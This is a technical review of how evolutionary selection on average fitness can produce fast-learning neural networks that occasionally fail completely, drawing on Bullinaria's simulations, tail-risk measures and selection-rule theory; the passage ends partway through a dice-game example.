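# Selection on mean performance and rare catastrophic failures in evolved learners

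## Evolved learners and what an average score leaves out

An evolved learner is a machine-learning system whose learning machinery comes from an evolutionary algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores them and breeds new candidates from the better ones. The evolved part can be a set of learning rates, the range from which a neural network draws its starting weights, a rule for changing those weights, or the program around a language model. The system still has to learn each new task itself, because evolution does not supply the answers.

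Evolution suits the job of designing learners partly because measurements of learning are noisy. *Using Evolution to Improve Neural Network Learning* (Bullinaria, 2007) argues that a population handles this noise better than a designer adjusting settings by hand. Researchers still use evolution to find algorithms that learn from reward, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with language models that propose code.

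Most evolutionary searches for learners score each candidate by its average performance. A learner can have an excellent average and still fail completely on a few tasks, and Bullinaria found that selecting for fast learning tends to produce such learners.

### Two loops, one inside the other

The inner loop is learning within a lifetime, and the outer loop is selection among genotypes, the inherited settings of the learners. In Bullinaria's networks the genotype holds ten numbers: four learning rates, four ranges for the starting weights, a momentum term that carries part of each weight change into the next, and a penalty on large weights. Each network starts with connection weights drawn at random from its inherited ranges, adjusts them throughout its life, and passes none of them on.

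One round of the outer loop goes like this:

1. Draw tasks from the task distribution, the class of tasks the learner should handle, with their frequencies. Bullinaria gave each network its own problem, in which random circles separate two classes of points in a square.
2. Let each individual learn. The network classifies a new point, receives the right answer and adjusts its weights.
3. Score each individual. The fitness is the share of new points that the network classifies correctly before it trains on them, over a set stretch of its life.
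4. Select parents from among the fitter individuals (the rule for choosing them affects which kinds of learner win).
5. Recombine. A child takes each setting from somewhere between the values of its two parents.
6. Mutate. Random noise shifts the child's settings, sometimes outside the parents' range.

The children then replace some or all of the population, and the loop starts again with fresh tasks.

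*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes this arrangement as a nonheritable loop inside a heritable one. Parents transmit the initial seed, not the version that learning has altered, and only a score passes from the inner loop to the outer. *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) tested whether evolution builds the solutions into the genotype over time, leaving learning with less to do. In the system it studied, evolved programs feed a conventional learner that starts afresh every generation. The gap between accuracy before and after learning generally widened over the generations. In systems like this one, an individual whose training goes wrong has little inborn competence to fall back on.

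The average enters through the definition of the outer problem. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroevolution*, a textbook, write the general form in their chapter *Optimization of Neural Network Designs*:

maximise F_u(p_u) = E[F_l(p_l) | p_u], where p_l = O_l(p_u)

Here p_u is the inherited settings, O_l is the learning process that turns them into a trained network p_l, and F_l is that network's performance. E is the expectation, or the average over everything random in the process. In the chapter's examples the learning process is also evolutionary, but the structure is the same. In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*, Marfinetz (2025) evolved rules for updating network weights and used a direct version of this formula, in which a rule's fitness was its mean score over three image-classification tasks with two random seeds per task. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution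 with Online Plasticity* (2026) likewise gives each candidate network new random weights in every episode, lets it adapt, and averages the returns.

### Why one genotype gets many scores

Training the same genotype twice usually produces different scores, so fitness is a random quantity. Its spread has several sources.

Task difficulty is the most obvious source of noise in a fitness score. The textbook's chapter on *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* describes a simulated two-legged walker on randomly generated ground, where a weak controller can get lucky with an easy map. When fitness was the score from a single attempt, the best controller later averaged only 220 to 230 points over 100 trials. When fitness was the average of 16 attempts, the final controller passed the 300 points that count as solving the task. These controllers do not learn during their lives, but the noise problem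 is the same for those that do. *Confidence-based Ranking with Adaptive Sampling for Noisy Black-Box Optimisation* (2026) calls averaging over repeated attempts explicit averaging. It gives a better estimate of a controller's mean score, but selection is still based on that mean.

Starting weights and training data also add spread to the results. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) randomised one source at a time, 200 times each, and found that resampling the data moved the results most. But the variances measured this way are not shares of a fixed total. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) held the order of the data and its random alterations constant and varied only the starting weights. In short training runs, the standard deviation of accuracy fell only from 0.45 to 0.38 points. The paper concludes that one random factor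 can be enough to produce the full variance, because training is so sensitive to small early differences.

The spread across runs also doesn't have to be bell-shaped. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on training models to operate a screen interface, reports a case in which about 40% of runs ended near a success rate of 0.09 and the other 60% near 0.80. The average, roughly 0.5, is far from both groups. The evidence for two separate peaks is only suggestive, since it comes from ten runs and the statistical test gave p = 0.07. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same kind of mixture of successful and failing runs, and analysed the probability of success separately from the performance of successful runs.

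Across a population, the variance of fitness equals the variance of the genotypes' mean scores plus the average variance within a genotype. Selection can use only the first term, because only differences between genotypes reflect inherited settings. To separate the two terms, Bullinaria tested each evolved individual on 50 different data sets, and on 100 in the related *Ensemble Techniques for Avoiding Poor Performance in Evolved Neural Networks*.

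Finally, the same procedure can produce different results in different evolutionary runs. Bullinaria ran one procedure 30 times. Nine runs settled on fast-learning populations and 21 on slow-learning ones, with nothing in between. A single run would have shown only one of these outcomes. Marfinetz made only one run and lists this as a limitation of the work.

### A steady learner and a risky one

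Suppose a steady learner, once trained, has a 2% error rate on every task. A risky learner has a 0.5% error rate on most tasks and a 60% error rate on a fraction p of them. If a catastrophic failure means an error rate that stays above, say, 30% after training, the steady learner never fails catastrophically, and the risky learner does so on a fraction p of tasks.

The mean error of the risky learner is

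0.5(1 − p) + 60p = 0.5 + 59.5p (in per cent),

which is below 2% whenever p is below 1.5/59.5, or about 2.5%. A learner that fails completely on one task in fifty therefore beats the steady learner on mean performance. At p = 1% its mean error is 1.095%, not much more than half the steady learner's.

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the risky learner it is 59.5² × p(1 − p), or about 35 at p = 1%. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 5.9 points, more than five times the mean. The variance shows that something is odd here, but it treats unusually good and unusually bad outcomes alike.

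A quantile is the score below which a given share of outcomes falls; the median is the 50% quantile. The risky learner's median and 95% quantile errors are both 0.5%, because it fails in only 1% of cases. Both would still be 0.5% if its error in those cases were 100% instead of 60%. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) describes the same problem with quantiles in engineering design, where the size of the outcomes beyond the chosen level can matter a great deal. Those outcomes are the tail of the distribution, which is at the high end for error scores.

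Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the tail by averaging outcomes over a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. At p = 1%, the risky learner's worst 5% is one part failures and four parts ordinary tasks, so its CVaR is (1 × 60 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 12.4%.

| Error at p = 1% | Steady learner | Risky learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1.095% |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 5.9 points |
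| Median | 2% | 0.5% |
| 95% quantile | 2% | 0.5% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 2% | 12.4% |
| Worst case | 2% | 60% |

The definition of CVaR needs care when many outcomes share the same value, as they do here. A common shortcut averages every outcome at or above the 95% quantile. That quantile is 0.5% and no task falls below it, so the shortcut returns the overall mean, 1.095%, which is too low. Averaging only the outcomes strictly above the quantile gives 60%, which is too high. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, traced such disagreements to jumps in the distribution and identified a version that behaves properly even when there are jumps. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) sets out an equivalent formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, a weighted average of the quantile and the outcomes beyond it. Here it gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 60, which is again 12.4%.

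Whether the risky learner does better depends heavily on the measure. It has the better mean if it fails on fewer than about one task in 40, but it has the better 5% CVaR only if it fails on fewer than about one in 800. If the learners are compared on their worst case, it loses at any failure rate above zero. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) discusses the mean, CVaR and worst case as criteria for fast-adapting learners.

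These figures assume knowledge of the full distribution, but an evolutionary algorithm has only a sample. A set of 16 random tasks has an 85% chance (0.99¹⁶) of containing no failure, in which case the risky learner scores 0.5% and shows no sign of its flaw. Marfinetz's scheme shows how this can weaken even a severe penalty. A run that diverges scores −1 and a good run scores about 0.9, so one divergence lowers a six-run average by roughly 0.3, far more than the 0.023 that separated the evolved rule from Adam, a standard optimiser. But a rule that diverges in 1% of runs avoids this penalty 94% of the time, because none of its six runs diverges.

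The same fraction p can also describe two different situations. The learner might fail every time on 1% of tasks, or it might fail on each task from 1% of starting weights. The table would be identical, but retrying from new weights would help only in the second case. In Bullinaria's results, different individuals could not cope at all with a small number of tasks, and it was hard to predict which individual would have trouble with which task, so these failures seem to fit neither extreme.

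### Disposable devices and a single machine

Whether rare catastrophic failures matter depends on how the learner is used. Bullinaria notes that an occasional disaster may be acceptable in a population of essentially disposable autonomous devices, but not in a single system sent to another planet at great expense.

If 1,000 risky learners each get their own randomly drawn task, about ten will fail. Their average error will be close to 1.1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points, so it will almost always be lower than that of steady learners. But if a single risky learner must learn 100 tasks in succession, and any failure destroys it, its chance of being destroyed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

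However, the calculation assumes that the devices fail independently. If all 1,000 face the same task, and the task rather than the starting weights causes the failure, they fail together, and the fleet is no safer than the single machine.

A mean error rate counts a task with 60% errors as exactly 30 times as bad as a task with 2%. That may be about right for a cheap device. But if the failure means losing the whole mission, an accurate entry in the sum might be 10,000 rather than 60, and the risky learner's mean would be around 100. So part of the problem comes from using a score that understates the loss, not from averaging itself.

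### Failing to learn and forgetting

So far, a catastrophic failure has meant a failure to learn, in which the learner trains on a new task and its error stays high. A learner can also master a task and then lose it while training on the next. Both failures leave a high error on one of the tasks after the second round of training, so a single test at the end is not enough to distinguish them.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) measures learning and forgetting separately for each task in a sequence of twenty. Learning accuracy is the return on a task at the end of training on it, and forgetting is how much of that return is lost by the end of the whole run. Better learning can come with more forgetting. In the paper's comparison, a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates its best individuals, was the best at acquiring new tasks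 but forgot more than an evolution strategy, which merges its variants into one network. (Evolution sets the weights directly in these systems, so they are not evolved learners, but the same measures apply to evolved learners.) The paper also combines the measures into one score, accuracy minus forgetting, which is the same for a learner that reaches 0.9 and loses 0.5 as for one that reaches only 0.4 and loses nothing.

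Loss of plasticity connects the two problems. A network that has trained on a long series of tasks may learn the next one less well than a fresh network would, and in that case its earlier training causes a failure to learn. Bullinaria's networks each started fresh and trained on a single task, with new samples arriving throughout their lifetimes. Their large errors were failures to learn, because they persisted through whole training runs and were not brief lapses by networks that otherwise performed well.

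## Experiments in which faster learning brought rare failures

The main evidence for rare failures in evolved learners comes from simulations that John Bullinaria, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, published between 2004 and 2007. These early simulations used networks with only about a hundred weights, which learned to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. Because the networks were so small, he could evolve dozens of populations under four selection schemes and compare how often their members failed. The schemes that rewarded fast learning more strongly produced faster learners, but also more learners that never mastered the task.

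The two papers with the main results use different samples. Bullinaria's 2006 paper, on ensembles, averages over ten runs of each scheme and tests every evolved individual on 100 data sets. Bullinaria's 2007 paper, the fullest account, reports 30 runs of one scheme and 20 of each of the others, and tests each individual on 50 data sets.

### The task and the networks

Each network receives the coordinates of a point in a square, two numbers between 0 and 1, and has one output for each of the two classes. An output counts as correct if it lies within 0.2 of its target, which is either 0 or 1. An undecided output of 0.5 therefore counts as an error, so an error rate above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a network has learned something false.

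Between the inputs and outputs is a layer of 20 hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the biases (constant terms added to each sum), this makes 102 adjustable weights. The network changes them by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

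change in w = −η_L × ∂E/∂w + α × (previous change in w)

Here E is the error on the current sample, η_L is the learning rate for part L of the network, and α is the momentum. The network's four parts are the weights into the hidden units, the hidden biases, the weights into the outputs, and the output biases. Each part has its own learning rate and its own range for the starting weights, which make up eight of the ten evolved settings. Bullinaria found that evolution reduced momentum and the weight penalty to negligible values, and that two of the starting ranges varied widely even within one run, a sign that they had little influence.

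When Bullinaria (2005), in *Evolving Neural Networks*, allowed only one learning rate for the whole network, the rate evolved to about 0.19, close to what designers usually choose by hand. With four separate rates, the evolved values differed by up to six orders of magnitude, and the networks learned much faster.

A simulated year is 1,200 training samples, and the population size is always 200. Learning and evolution are both measured in these years, so a network that has trained on 60,000 samples is 50 years old. A year has to be short compared with the time needed to learn the task, because if every network mastered its circle within the first year, an annual test would not show which had done so sooner.

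### Four selection schemes

In the simplest scheme, G1, all the networks learn for 60 simulated years, and each network's fitness is its performance in the final year. Learning speed is not scored directly. Children of the fitter half then replace the less fit half. The fitter genotypes stay in the population, but their networks, like the children's, start from new random weights.

G1+G1 begins in the same way. Once about half of each generation reliably reaches perfect performance, fitness becomes the average over the last two years, then the last three, and so on. A network that masters the task early has more good years in its average. Bullinaria also considered shortening the training period step by step, but this did not work well because stretches of unusually easy samples shortened it too quickly, and too many individuals then ran out of time to learn.

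In the second stage of G1+G2, fitness depends on how soon a network reaches zero errors. The first stage is necessary because networks in early generations cannot reach zero errors.

In the steady-state scheme, networks of all ages live side by side instead of in separate generations. Each year, 10% of the population die after losing a pairwise comparison of fitness. Some of the oldest also die, and children of the fitter individuals replace those that die. A newborn therefore has to compete with adults that have already learned their tasks.

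A rough calculation shows how strongly this favours fast learning. Removing 10% of 200 networks takes 20 comparisons between pairs, so each network has about a 20% chance of being in one in a given year. If a network loses every comparison until it has learned its task, it has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of surviving four years of learning, but only a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of surviving eight. The real difference would be smaller, because two networks that are still learning are sometimes compared with each other and one of them survives, but it is still far larger than the disadvantage of a 1% chance of never learning.

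### Fast and slow populations

The nine fast and 21 slow populations mentioned earlier came from the 30 steady-state runs in the 2007 paper. In both groups, the most common result after training was zero errors. But between the ages of 50 and 60, the fast populations had around forty times as many years with more than 30% wrong answers as the slow populations.

Such failures were rare even among the fast learners. Both papers plot the total share of error counts above 30 on an axis that ends at 0.9%, which implies a rate below about one in a hundred. A rate forty times lower would be below about one in 4,000. The fast learners' low failure rate resembles that of the risky learner in the earlier example, which failed 1% of the time, but their failures varied in size.

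Bullinaria (2004), in *Generational versus Steady-State Evolution for Optimizing Neural Network Learning*, had already reported the same pattern. Six of 20 steady-state runs produced the faster-learning kind of population and 14 produced the slower kind. The faster learners had about thirty times as many error counts above 20. The 2004 results don't independently confirm the 2007 paper, which brings together and extends results from the earlier conference papers and may include some of the same runs.

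Which group had the lower average error depends on when the error is measured. During evolution, when networks of all ages lived together, the fast populations had the lower average error because their members spent less time learning. But Bullinaria found in 2005 that the slow learners had the lower average error at the end of training. By then the fast learners had lost most of their advantage, while their few complete failures still raised their average.

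To test whether the slow learners had a real evolutionary advantage, Bullinaria combined 100 fast and 100 slow individuals in one population and let it evolve. He did this with five populations, under every scheme. The fast learners took over each time, sometimes within three generations.

The result under G1 is the most surprising. G1 scores only the final year, when the slow learners had the lower mean error in the 2005 tests, so selection on the expected final score should have favoured them. A likely explanation is that G1 selects on rank in a single measurement rather than on the expected score. It keeps the top half of the population (truncation selection), so a complete failure is penalised no more than any other score in the bottom half. The slow populations more often had a few errors left in their final years, which would rank them behind the many fast learners with none. This explanation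 combines results from two papers, neither of which measured the expected score and the takeover in the same populations.

The slow populations were stable because they were stuck at a local optimum, not because selection favored their reliability. Small changes made them worse, even though a better solution existed further away. Five of them evolved for a further 240,000 simulated years under each of the generational schemes, and all of them stayed slow. These more reliable populations had arisen largely because the starting genotypes varied too little. When the initial learning rates and weight ranges were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, all ten steady-state runs produced fast learners.

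When Bullinaria doubled the typical size of a mutation and raised the share of very large ones from 2% to 5%, six of ten runs produced fast learners with a heavier tail of large errors. In the other four, the learning rates kept rising, on a plot whose scale extends to 10¹¹. Some individuals in these four populations could learn extremely quickly, and their success drove the rates up, but average performance was poor. Heavy mutation partly explains the poor average, since it keeps adding badly adjusted individuals. Even so, these runs show that selection can favour a setting for its occasional successes while most of the population does badly.

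### Learning speed and the tail

The four schemes came out in the same order for learning speed and for the frequency of very large errors. These are the results for the ten runs of each scheme in the 2006 paper:

| Scheme | Simulated years for evolution to settle | Learning speed | Very large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | about 300,000 | slowest | fewest |
| G1+G1 | about 180,000 | third | third |
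| G1+G2 | about 120,000 | second | second |
| Steady state, fast populations only | about 30,000 | fastest | most |

Median error rates were similar under all four schemes, so the medians alone give little reason to prefer one. The gain in speed is clearer from the age at which a network first completes a full year without errors. The most common age was about eight years under G1 and about four in the steady-state populations. That could be a worthwhile improvement in a system that has to learn while it operates.

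The 2007 paper, with 20 generational runs per scheme, found the same order and describes the tails in more detail. Under plain G1, the tail was about as thin as in the slow steady-state populations. Under G1+G1, large errors became steadily rarer as their size increased. Under G1+G2, the frequency of errors stopped falling with size at a level between those of the fast and slow steady-state populations, so there was a group of very bad results well separated from the ordinary ones.

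The most useful comparison for a designer may be between G1 and the rest. Selection in G1 never rewarded speed, yet after 240,000 simulated years its networks were only slightly slower than the others by the median and quartiles. Given time, selection for good performance at age 60 was enough to produce fast learners, and G1 had far fewer complete failures than the groups that were slightly faster.

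The 2006 averages cover only successful runs. Bullinaria excluded the steady-state populations that got stuck at an inferior solution, which were the slow populations with few catastrophic failures. Excluding them makes sense for comparing the best that each scheme can do, but it also removes the reliable learners from the averages. If all 30 steady-state runs from 2007 are pooled, the average rate of large errors is (9 × 40 + 21 × 1)/30, or about 13 times the rate in a slow population and about a third of the rate in the fast populations.

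The results are also less precise than they look. The standard errors are 140 times smaller than the standard deviations in the 2006 paper and 100 times smaller in the 2007 paper. These factors match √(200 × 100) and √(200 × 50), the square roots of the number of individuals times the number of data sets. The calculation therefore seems to treat every test as independent, although the members of a population are closely related. The relevant sample for a claim about the schemes themselves is the 10 to 30 evolutionary runs.

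Selection can also favour steadier learners over faster ones when fitness is measured over a longer period. In *On the Evolution of Irrational Behaviour*, Bullinaria (2004) evolved networks that had to learn two classifications at once, and these networks used separate hidden units for each task. He compared them with networks that shared all their hidden units between the tasks, with learning settings evolved for that design. The shared networks reached their first perfect week sooner, but the separate networks reached their first perfect year sooner, at an average age of 15.7 years against 20.1. Fitness in this simulation depended on performance over a whole year.

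In G1+G1, by contrast, lengthening the period increased the number of failures. The extra years came from earlier in training, so counting them rewarded early mastery more than consistency after learning. The chapter's result also concerns small lapses by networks that had mostly learned their tasks, rather than failures to learn at all.

### What the failures looked like

Many individuals each failed on a few tasks, and Bullinaria could not easily predict which ones. The 2005 paper reports that individuals occasionally received a combination of task and starting weights on which they performed very badly throughout their lives. So an individual's failure on a circle does not show that the circle is too hard, or that the individual would fail on it again from different weights. Inherited settings still matter, because slow learners rarely had this problem. Retraining the same individual from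 new starting weights also left a significant number of very large errors.

The papers do not report how much of the failure rate comes from the task, the starting weights, the genotype, or particular combinations of the three. Measuring this would require training the same individuals repeatedly on the same tasks. Without such figures, "unpredictable" means only that Bullinaria found no obvious pattern, and the difficult combinations might share a feature that nobody measured.

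In most training runs, the network made no large errors after a very early age, which could in principle make the persistent failures easy to detect during operation. A network that is still wrong on a third of its samples after several times the usual learning period probably belongs to the failing group.

The pattern also helps explain why selection did so little to reduce the failures. No genotype was bad enough to be eliminated quickly, and a fast learner could benefit from its speed in every evaluation where it did not fail.

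### Did pressure for speed cause the failures?

Bullinaria's 2007 paper says only that it "seems likely" that the pressure to learn quickly is at the root of the problem. Another of his papers, *Evolved Age Dependent Plasticity Improves Neural Network Performance* (2005), uses nearly the same sentence but attributes the problem to the relatively large evolved learning rates. The two explanations are compatible, since selection for speed could raise the learning rates, which could then cause the failures. They still need separate evidence, because one is about what selection rewards and the other is about how the resulting networks learn.

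The three generational schemes provide the best support for the first explanation. They share the same population size, first stage and way of producing children, and differ mainly in how much the second stage rewards speed. Large errors were more common in G1+G1 than in G1, and more common still in G1+G2.

The steady-state scheme is a weaker test because it differs in many other ways, including how quickly the population turns over. G1 produces 100 children every 60 simulated years, or fewer than two a year, while the steady-state scheme produces at least 20 a year. The 2006 paper treats the shorter settling times as a clear reflection of greater pressure for speed, but the tenfold difference disappears when settling time is measured in births. G1 needed about 500,000 births (5,000 generations of 100), and the steady-state scheme needed at least 600,000. The steady-state scheme may still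 select more strongly for speed, but its settling time is not good evidence of that.

Mutation may also contribute to the tail of rare failures. A population always contains some children with recent harmful mutations, and the schemes may differ in how quickly they remove them. This probably does not explain most of the tail, because badly mutated individuals should fail on many tasks, and the failures in Bullinaria's experiments were spread over many individuals, each of which failed on a few tasks.

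To support the second explanation, Bullinaria pointed to networks that evolved under G1 with a single learning rate of about 0.2. Very few of them made very large errors after age 50, but most had not fully learned the task by age 60. They also had only one learning rate, while the others had four, so the networks differed in more than the size of their rates.

*Evolving Neural Networks* reports the closest thing to a direct test. Bullinaria kept all the fast learners' inherited settings but made their learning rates decline with age, following an average schedule from other evolved populations. The occasional very poor performances disappeared. Because only the schedule changed, this is good evidence that learning rates must stay high for most of these failures to occur.

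The same test is evidence against a simple trade-off between speed and reliability. With declining rates, the networks also learned much faster on average, so fast learning by itself did not make them fail. The trade-off appeared when each network had to use the same rates for life, both for rapid early learning and for fine adjustment later.

The evolved learning rates fit this account less well, because they looked rather similar under all four schemes even though the frequency of large errors differed many times over. Bullinaria plotted the rates on a scale covering eight orders of magnitude, where a twofold or threefold difference would be hard to see, and differences that small might have had a large effect. The starting weight ranges, which evolved together with the rates, may also have contributed. None of these papers reports an experiment that raised the learning rates of a fixed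 genotype step by step and counted the failures, or one that changed only the reward for speed within the steady-state scheme.

### Saturated units as a possible mechanism

High learning rates could cause lasting failures through saturation. A sigmoid unit saturates when its incoming sum is so far from zero that its output is almost exactly 0 or 1. The curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the weights barely changes the output. If the output is o, the slope is o(1 − o), which is 0.25 when the incoming sum is 0 but only about 0.000045 when the sum is 10.

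Bullinaria (2003), in *Optimizing the Learning of Binary Mappings*, describes how this can trap a network at its outputs. If training minimises the squared error, the change in an output weight is proportional to

h × (t − o) × o(1 − o)

where h is the activity of the hidden unit and t is the target. An output that is completely wrong has a large error term, t − o, but its slope term is close to zero, so it hardly changes. The cross-entropy error, an alternative measure suited to classification, removes the slope term and leaves h × (t − o). A completely wrong output then produces a large correction.

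In that paper Bullinaria also let evolution add a constant to the slope term, which would keep it from reaching zero. The constant grew so large that it swamped the slope, and training on squared error closely approximated training on cross-entropy. The 2006 and 2007 experiments used cross-entropy from the start, so output units in those networks could not get stuck in this way.

The hidden units could still saturate. Whichever error measure is used at the outputs, corrections to a hidden unit's incoming weights contain the factor h(1 − h), where h is the unit's activity. If h is close to 0 or 1 for every point in the square, the unit contributes only a constant and its incoming weights barely change. With very high learning rates, a few early mistakes could push many hidden units into this state. A network with 20 hidden units could probably lose several and still approximate the circle,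 since that takes only a few straight boundaries. Failure would then require an unlucky combination of starting weights and early samples, which would explain why it was rare and hard to predict.

This is an inference, because none of the papers reports the activity of the hidden units in failed networks. The 2007 paper cites work on premature saturation when explaining that it is risky to start evolution from a very wide range of settings, because many combinations of very large starting weights and learning rates give extremely poor networks. The fast learners that failed on a few tasks, however, had settings that worked nearly all the time.

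A 2003 experiment by Bullinaria is also evidence against saturation as the whole explanation. He let evolution add a constant to the slope at the hidden layer as well, and the constant fell to practically zero, so protection against flat slopes there brought no visible benefit. However, the experiment used other tasks, and its fitness function, 1/log(1 + number of errors), gave little weight to the difference between a bad result and a terrible one. Selection could therefore easily have missed a remedy for rare failures.

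The test with declining learning rates is a more serious problem for the saturation explanation. The schedule starts at the full rate, so the first corrections are as large as before. If those corrections froze the hidden units permanently, lowering the rate later should not have freed them. The result fits better with overshooting, in which each correction is so large that the weights keep jumping past a good solution until the rate comes down. Saturation could still play a part if it took many large corrections to push enough units into the flat region. Recording the hidden activity and the size of the weight changes in failed networks would distinguish the two, since saturated units would barely change, whereas overshooting would keep the weights moving.

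### Replications and later work

A limited search found no independent replication of these experiments. All the results on rare failures described here come from one researcher, one family of simulations and one class of simple tasks. Bullinaria thought it reasonable to expect similar results on more realistic classification problems, but he did not test this in the papers. *Dr John A. Bullinaria's Publications*, a list that runs to 2024, contains no title after 2007 that refers to the problem.

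Later work continued to evolve learning rates. *Evolving Neural Networks for Improved Incremental Learning Performance* (Bullinaria, 2010) is about forgetting rather than failures to learn. Bullinaria evolved network and learning settings for tasks in which new data arrive in batches and the network must retain what it already knows. He used populations of 100 and at least ten runs per experiment, and the evolved networks did considerably better than networks with standard settings.

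*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024) addresses learning speed more directly, using a biological model in which both the learning rate and the length of the learning period evolve. Some environments led to fewer learning episodes with larger learning rates. Longer learning periods did not always lead to better performance, because the evolved networks differed in how effectively they learned. The model is another case in which selection adjusts learning speed to the environment, but it does not repeat Bullinaria's comparison of selection schemes.

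## What each selection rule rewards

An evolutionary algorithm uses a fixed rule to select which individuals reproduce based on their scores. When scores are noisy, the choice of rule can decide which genotype wins. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) analysed three common rules in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. Proportional selection makes an individual's chance of reproducing proportional to its score, and it favours the genotype with the highest mean score. Truncation selection lets only a fixed top share of the population reproduce, and it favours the genotype with the highest score quantile at the cut-off. Tournament selection draws a few individuals at random and lets the best one reproduce, and it may not settle on any genotype.

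Much of the earlier theory assumed that noise adds a normally distributed error to a true score. Under that assumption, the genotype with the highest mean also has the highest median, so the rules favor the same genotype. They can favor different genotypes when a learner usually does very well but occasionally fails completely, because its median is much better than its mean.

### Proportional selection and the mean

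The analysis uses an infinite population with a finite number of genotypes, all present at the start. Each individual receives one random score from its genotype's distribution. Because the population is infinite, if a genotype has a 3% chance of failing, exactly 3% of its carriers fail. There is no mutation or recombination, so only selection changes the genotypes' shares.

Let w_i be the share of genotype i and v_i its mean score. Under proportional selection, the individuals with score x leave offspring in proportion to x. Adding up over all scores gives genotype i a total proportional to w_i × v_i, so

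w_i(t + 1) = w_i(t) × v_i / Σ_j w_j(t) v_j

The sum in the denominator only makes the shares add up to 1. Convergence follows from comparing any genotype i with genotype n, which has the highest mean. The denominator cancels, and after t generations

w_i(t) / w_n(t) = [w_i(0) / w_n(0)] × (v_i / v_n)^t

Since v_i is smaller than v_n, this ratio shrinks towards zero, and genotype n takes over. Goschin and colleagues prove the result by induction on an equivalent formula. They call it a folk theorem and say they could not find a general proof in the literature. The result requires non-negative scores, and genotypes with equal means count as one.

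The formula also shows how slow this process can be. In the earlier example, the steady learner has a 2% error rate on every task, while the risky one has a 0.5% error rate on most tasks and 60% when it fails. If the risky learner fails on 3% of tasks, its mean error is 2.285%. If fitness is the percentage of correct answers, the steady learner's mean score is 98 and the risky learner's is 97.715. Starting from equal shares of the population, the steady learner would need nearly 1,600 generations to reach 99%. In a finite population, chance could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

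Proportional selection also maximises the mean of whatever score the algorithm uses, which need not be the mean the designer cares about. Suppose fitness is 1 divided by the error percentage. The steady learner scores 0.5, while the risky learner averages about 1.94, so selection strongly favours the risky learner. Designers can also use this property to penalise failures, by changing the score so that bad outcomes count for more.

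### Truncation selection and the quantile at the cut-off

Under truncation, a share θ of the population reproduces. Let G_i(x) be the chance that genotype i scores at least x, and let x_i be the score for which G_i(x_i) = θ. Then x_i is the genotype's 90% quantile when θ is 10% and its median when θ is 50%.

The whole population has a cut-off, x_c, which exactly a share θ of individuals reach:

Σ_i w_i(t) G_i(x_c) = θ

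Of the individuals with genotype i, a fraction G_i(x_c) survive, so

w_i(t + 1) = w_i(t) × G_i(x_c) / θ

A genotype grows if more than a share θ of its individuals pass the cut-off. How far a score falls above or below the cut-off makes no difference. The cut-off changes as the population changes, so convergence is harder to prove than under proportional selection. The proof has three steps. The genotypes are numbered so that genotype n has the highest x_i and genotype n − 1 the next highest.

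1. The cut-off rises every generation. At the old cut-off, the share of the new population that passes is Σ w_i G_i² / θ. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, which here is θ², so this share is at least θ. It is larger than θ unless all the genotypes present pass equally often. More individuals now reach the old cut-off than can reproduce, so the new one must be higher.
2. The cut-off eventually passes x_(n−1). As long as it has not, genotype n multiplies its share each generation by at least G_n(x_(n−1)) / θ, which is greater than 1. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this growth can last only a finite number of generations.
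3. From then on, fewer than a share θ of the individuals of every other genotype pass the cut-off. Each of these genotypes shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per generation, and genotype n takes over.

The third step in the published proof has a small gap. It uses the pass rate of genotype n − 1 as an upper limit for all the weaker genotypes, although one of them could have a higher pass rate at that cut-off. The proof works if the limit is instead the largest pass rate among them, since all these rates are below θ.

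The theorem also assumes that scores vary continuously over the same range for every genotype, that no single score has positive probability, and that no two genotypes have the same x_i. Error counts with many ties at zero violate these conditions.

In one of the paper's examples, scores lie between 0 and 1 and follow beta distributions. Beta(10, 3) has the highest mean, 0.77, and wins under proportional selection and under truncation at the top 40%. Under truncation at the top 10%, Beta(½, ½) wins, although its mean is only 0.5. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and about a fifth of them are below 0.1.

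### The Die4 game

Goschin and colleagues invented a dice game called Die4 to test the theory. A player rolls a six-sided die repeatedly and adds up the results, but if the player rolls a 4, the game ends and the player loses everything. The genotype is a single number, the total at which the player stops.

Suppose the player has s points and rolls once more. One time in six, the score falls to zero. The other five results add 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6 points, which sum to 17, so the expected score after the roll is

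(5s + 17) / 6

With fewer than 17 points, rolling again has a higher expected score than stopping. At exactly 17, the two are equal, so the thresholds 17 and 18 share the highest mean.

The simplest experiment allowed only the thresholds 10, 16 and 22. It used populations of 100, ran for 1,000 generations and repeated each run 20 times. Occasional mutations replaced an individual's threshold with one of the three at random. The score distributions follow directly from the rules of the game:

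| Threshold | Chance of scoring | Mean | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.2% | 6.32 | 10 | 13 |
| 16 | 39.7% | 7.00 | 0 | 19 |
| 22 | 29.0% | 6.85 | 0 | 24 |

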